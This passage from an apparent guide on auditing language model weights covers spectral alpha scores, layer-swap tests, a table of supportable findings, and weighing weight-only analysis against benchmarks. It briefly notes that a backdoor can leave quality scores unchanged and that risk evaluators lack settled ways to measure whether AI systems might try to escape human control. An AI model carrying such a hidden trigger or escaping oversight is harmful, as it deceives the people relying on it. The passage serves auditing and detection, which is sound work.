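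The auditor should also list every matrix that the program skipped and every alpha left out of an average. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticized the company for, among other things, counting a missing survey response as a negative one. An auditor who treats a skipped layer as healthy makes the same mistake. METR found that section's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because other evidence about the model had since appeared. The conclusion of a weight-only report can likewise be correct even when its numbers don't support it.

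### Testing a flagged layer

The flag identifies a matrix to investigate, but the auditor has to run the model to find out whether the difference matters. Because the developer started from a known base model, the auditor can replace the flagged matrix with the base model's version and compare the model's answers to the same questions before and after the replacement.

Suppose the auditor asks both versions 1,000 new questions from the intended task. On 940 of them, both are right or both are wrong. On the other 60, the repaired version is right 42 times and the original 18 times, which makes the repaired version 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall. If the replacement made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the auditor can report that the flagged matrix reduces accuracy on this task.

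As a control, the auditor can replace an unflagged matrix in the same way. If that improves accuracy just as much, the fine-tuning may have done general damage, and the flag did not help to locate it. Restoring layer 14's old matrix could also make the model worse, because fine-tuning may have changed that layer to teach the model something useful. If restoring it doesn't change accuracy, the auditor should report both the unusual alpha and the lack of a measurable effect.

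If the auditor suspects a backdoor, searching for triggers is more appropriate than running another accuracy test. An auditor who finds no unusual layers should still run the ordinary tests.

### Findings that weights can and cannot support

| Finding | Do the weights support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the file the developer published." | Yes, if the hashes match | Even a small change to the file would change the hash |
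| "A matrix in layer 14 differs from its counterparts in six sister models." | Yes | It reports a measurement and names the comparison |
| "Most of the matrices are nearly identical to those of model X." | Yes | Direct comparison shows this, and it is strong evidence of a shared origin |
| "Layer 14 is undertrained." | No | Some very well-trained models also have layers with high alphas |
| "The model has not memorised its training data, because it has no traps." | No | A small digit network memorised its training images without any traps |
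| "This model is 90% accurate." | No | The file doesn't contain the task, and no general formula converts a score into an accuracy |
| "This model is safe." | No | A backdoor can leave quality scores unchanged, and safety depends on how people use the model |

Publicity for the tool overstates what these findings support. The introduction to TWIML AI's interview with Charles Martin, *Grokking, Generalization Collapse, and the Dynamics of Training Deep Neural Networks*, describes a metric that reveals whether each layer is "underfit, overfit, or optimally tuned". An auditor who copies those labels into a report presents a rule of thumb as a diagnosis. A better report gives the alpha, the comparison group and the result of the follow-up test, and mentions the label only as the developers' interpretation.

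Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can and let other scientists form their own views, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Spectral scores also lack settled standards, so the auditor in the example could publish the hash, the settings, the full table of layers and the code. A reader who doubts the choice of cut-off could then repeat the fit with a different one.

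### When to run benchmarks instead

A direct test is better evidence of accuracy than any spectral score. Auditors therefore have reason to use weight-only methods when direct testing is expensive, when they have no test data, or when test questions may have leaked into the training data.

Weight-only analysis takes less computation than running a benchmark, but few auditors would need the saving. Finding all the eigenvalues of LLaMA-7B's attention and feed-forward matrices takes roughly 70 trillion arithmetic operations, about as many as running the model on 5,000 tokens of text. A benchmark of 400 questions at 200 tokens each would use 80,000 tokens, or about 15 times as much computation, which graphics processors can do quickly for a model of this size.

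The saving in memory matters more. A program can load one matrix at a time, and LLaMA-7B's feed-forward matrices take about 180 megabytes each at four bytes per weight, while running the model normally requires about 13 gigabytes. Most small organisations can't run a model with a trillion parameters, which needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, but they could still compute its spectra slowly on an ordinary workstation. However, the evidence for spectral scores is weakest for such models, so renting suitable hardware for a short test may be a better use of money.

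Leaked questions can raise a model's benchmark result without making it better at the task. Calculating a spectral score doesn't involve those questions, so they can't inflate it as directly. The risk of leaks is a good reason to distrust a published benchmark result, but it doesn't make the spectral score accurate. Researchers validated spectral scores against benchmark results, so any contamination in those results would also affect the validation. An auditor can avoid the leak and still measure performance directly by writing new questions and keeping them private.

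Weight-only scores are most useful when there are many similar candidates and testing each one takes a lot of work. Suppose a hospital is choosing among 200 fine-tuned versions of one model, and its doctors have time to grade the answers of only 20. Suppose also that a score orders 70% of pairs correctly, as average alpha did for networks of equal depth in the CIFAR-10 part of the 2020 contest. If quality and the score both follow bell curves, the best model will be among the 20 with the best scores about two times in three. A random selection of 20 would include it one time in ten.

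If the relationship is equally strong but better scores go with worse answers for these models, the same procedure will almost always discard the best one. The hospital can guard against this by first testing ten randomly chosen models, which will usually show whether better scores go with better answers. Only ten tests then remain for the models with the best scores, which lowers the chance of including the best model to about one in two. If the first ten results show no clear relationship, the hospital should ignore the score and choose the remaining ten at random.
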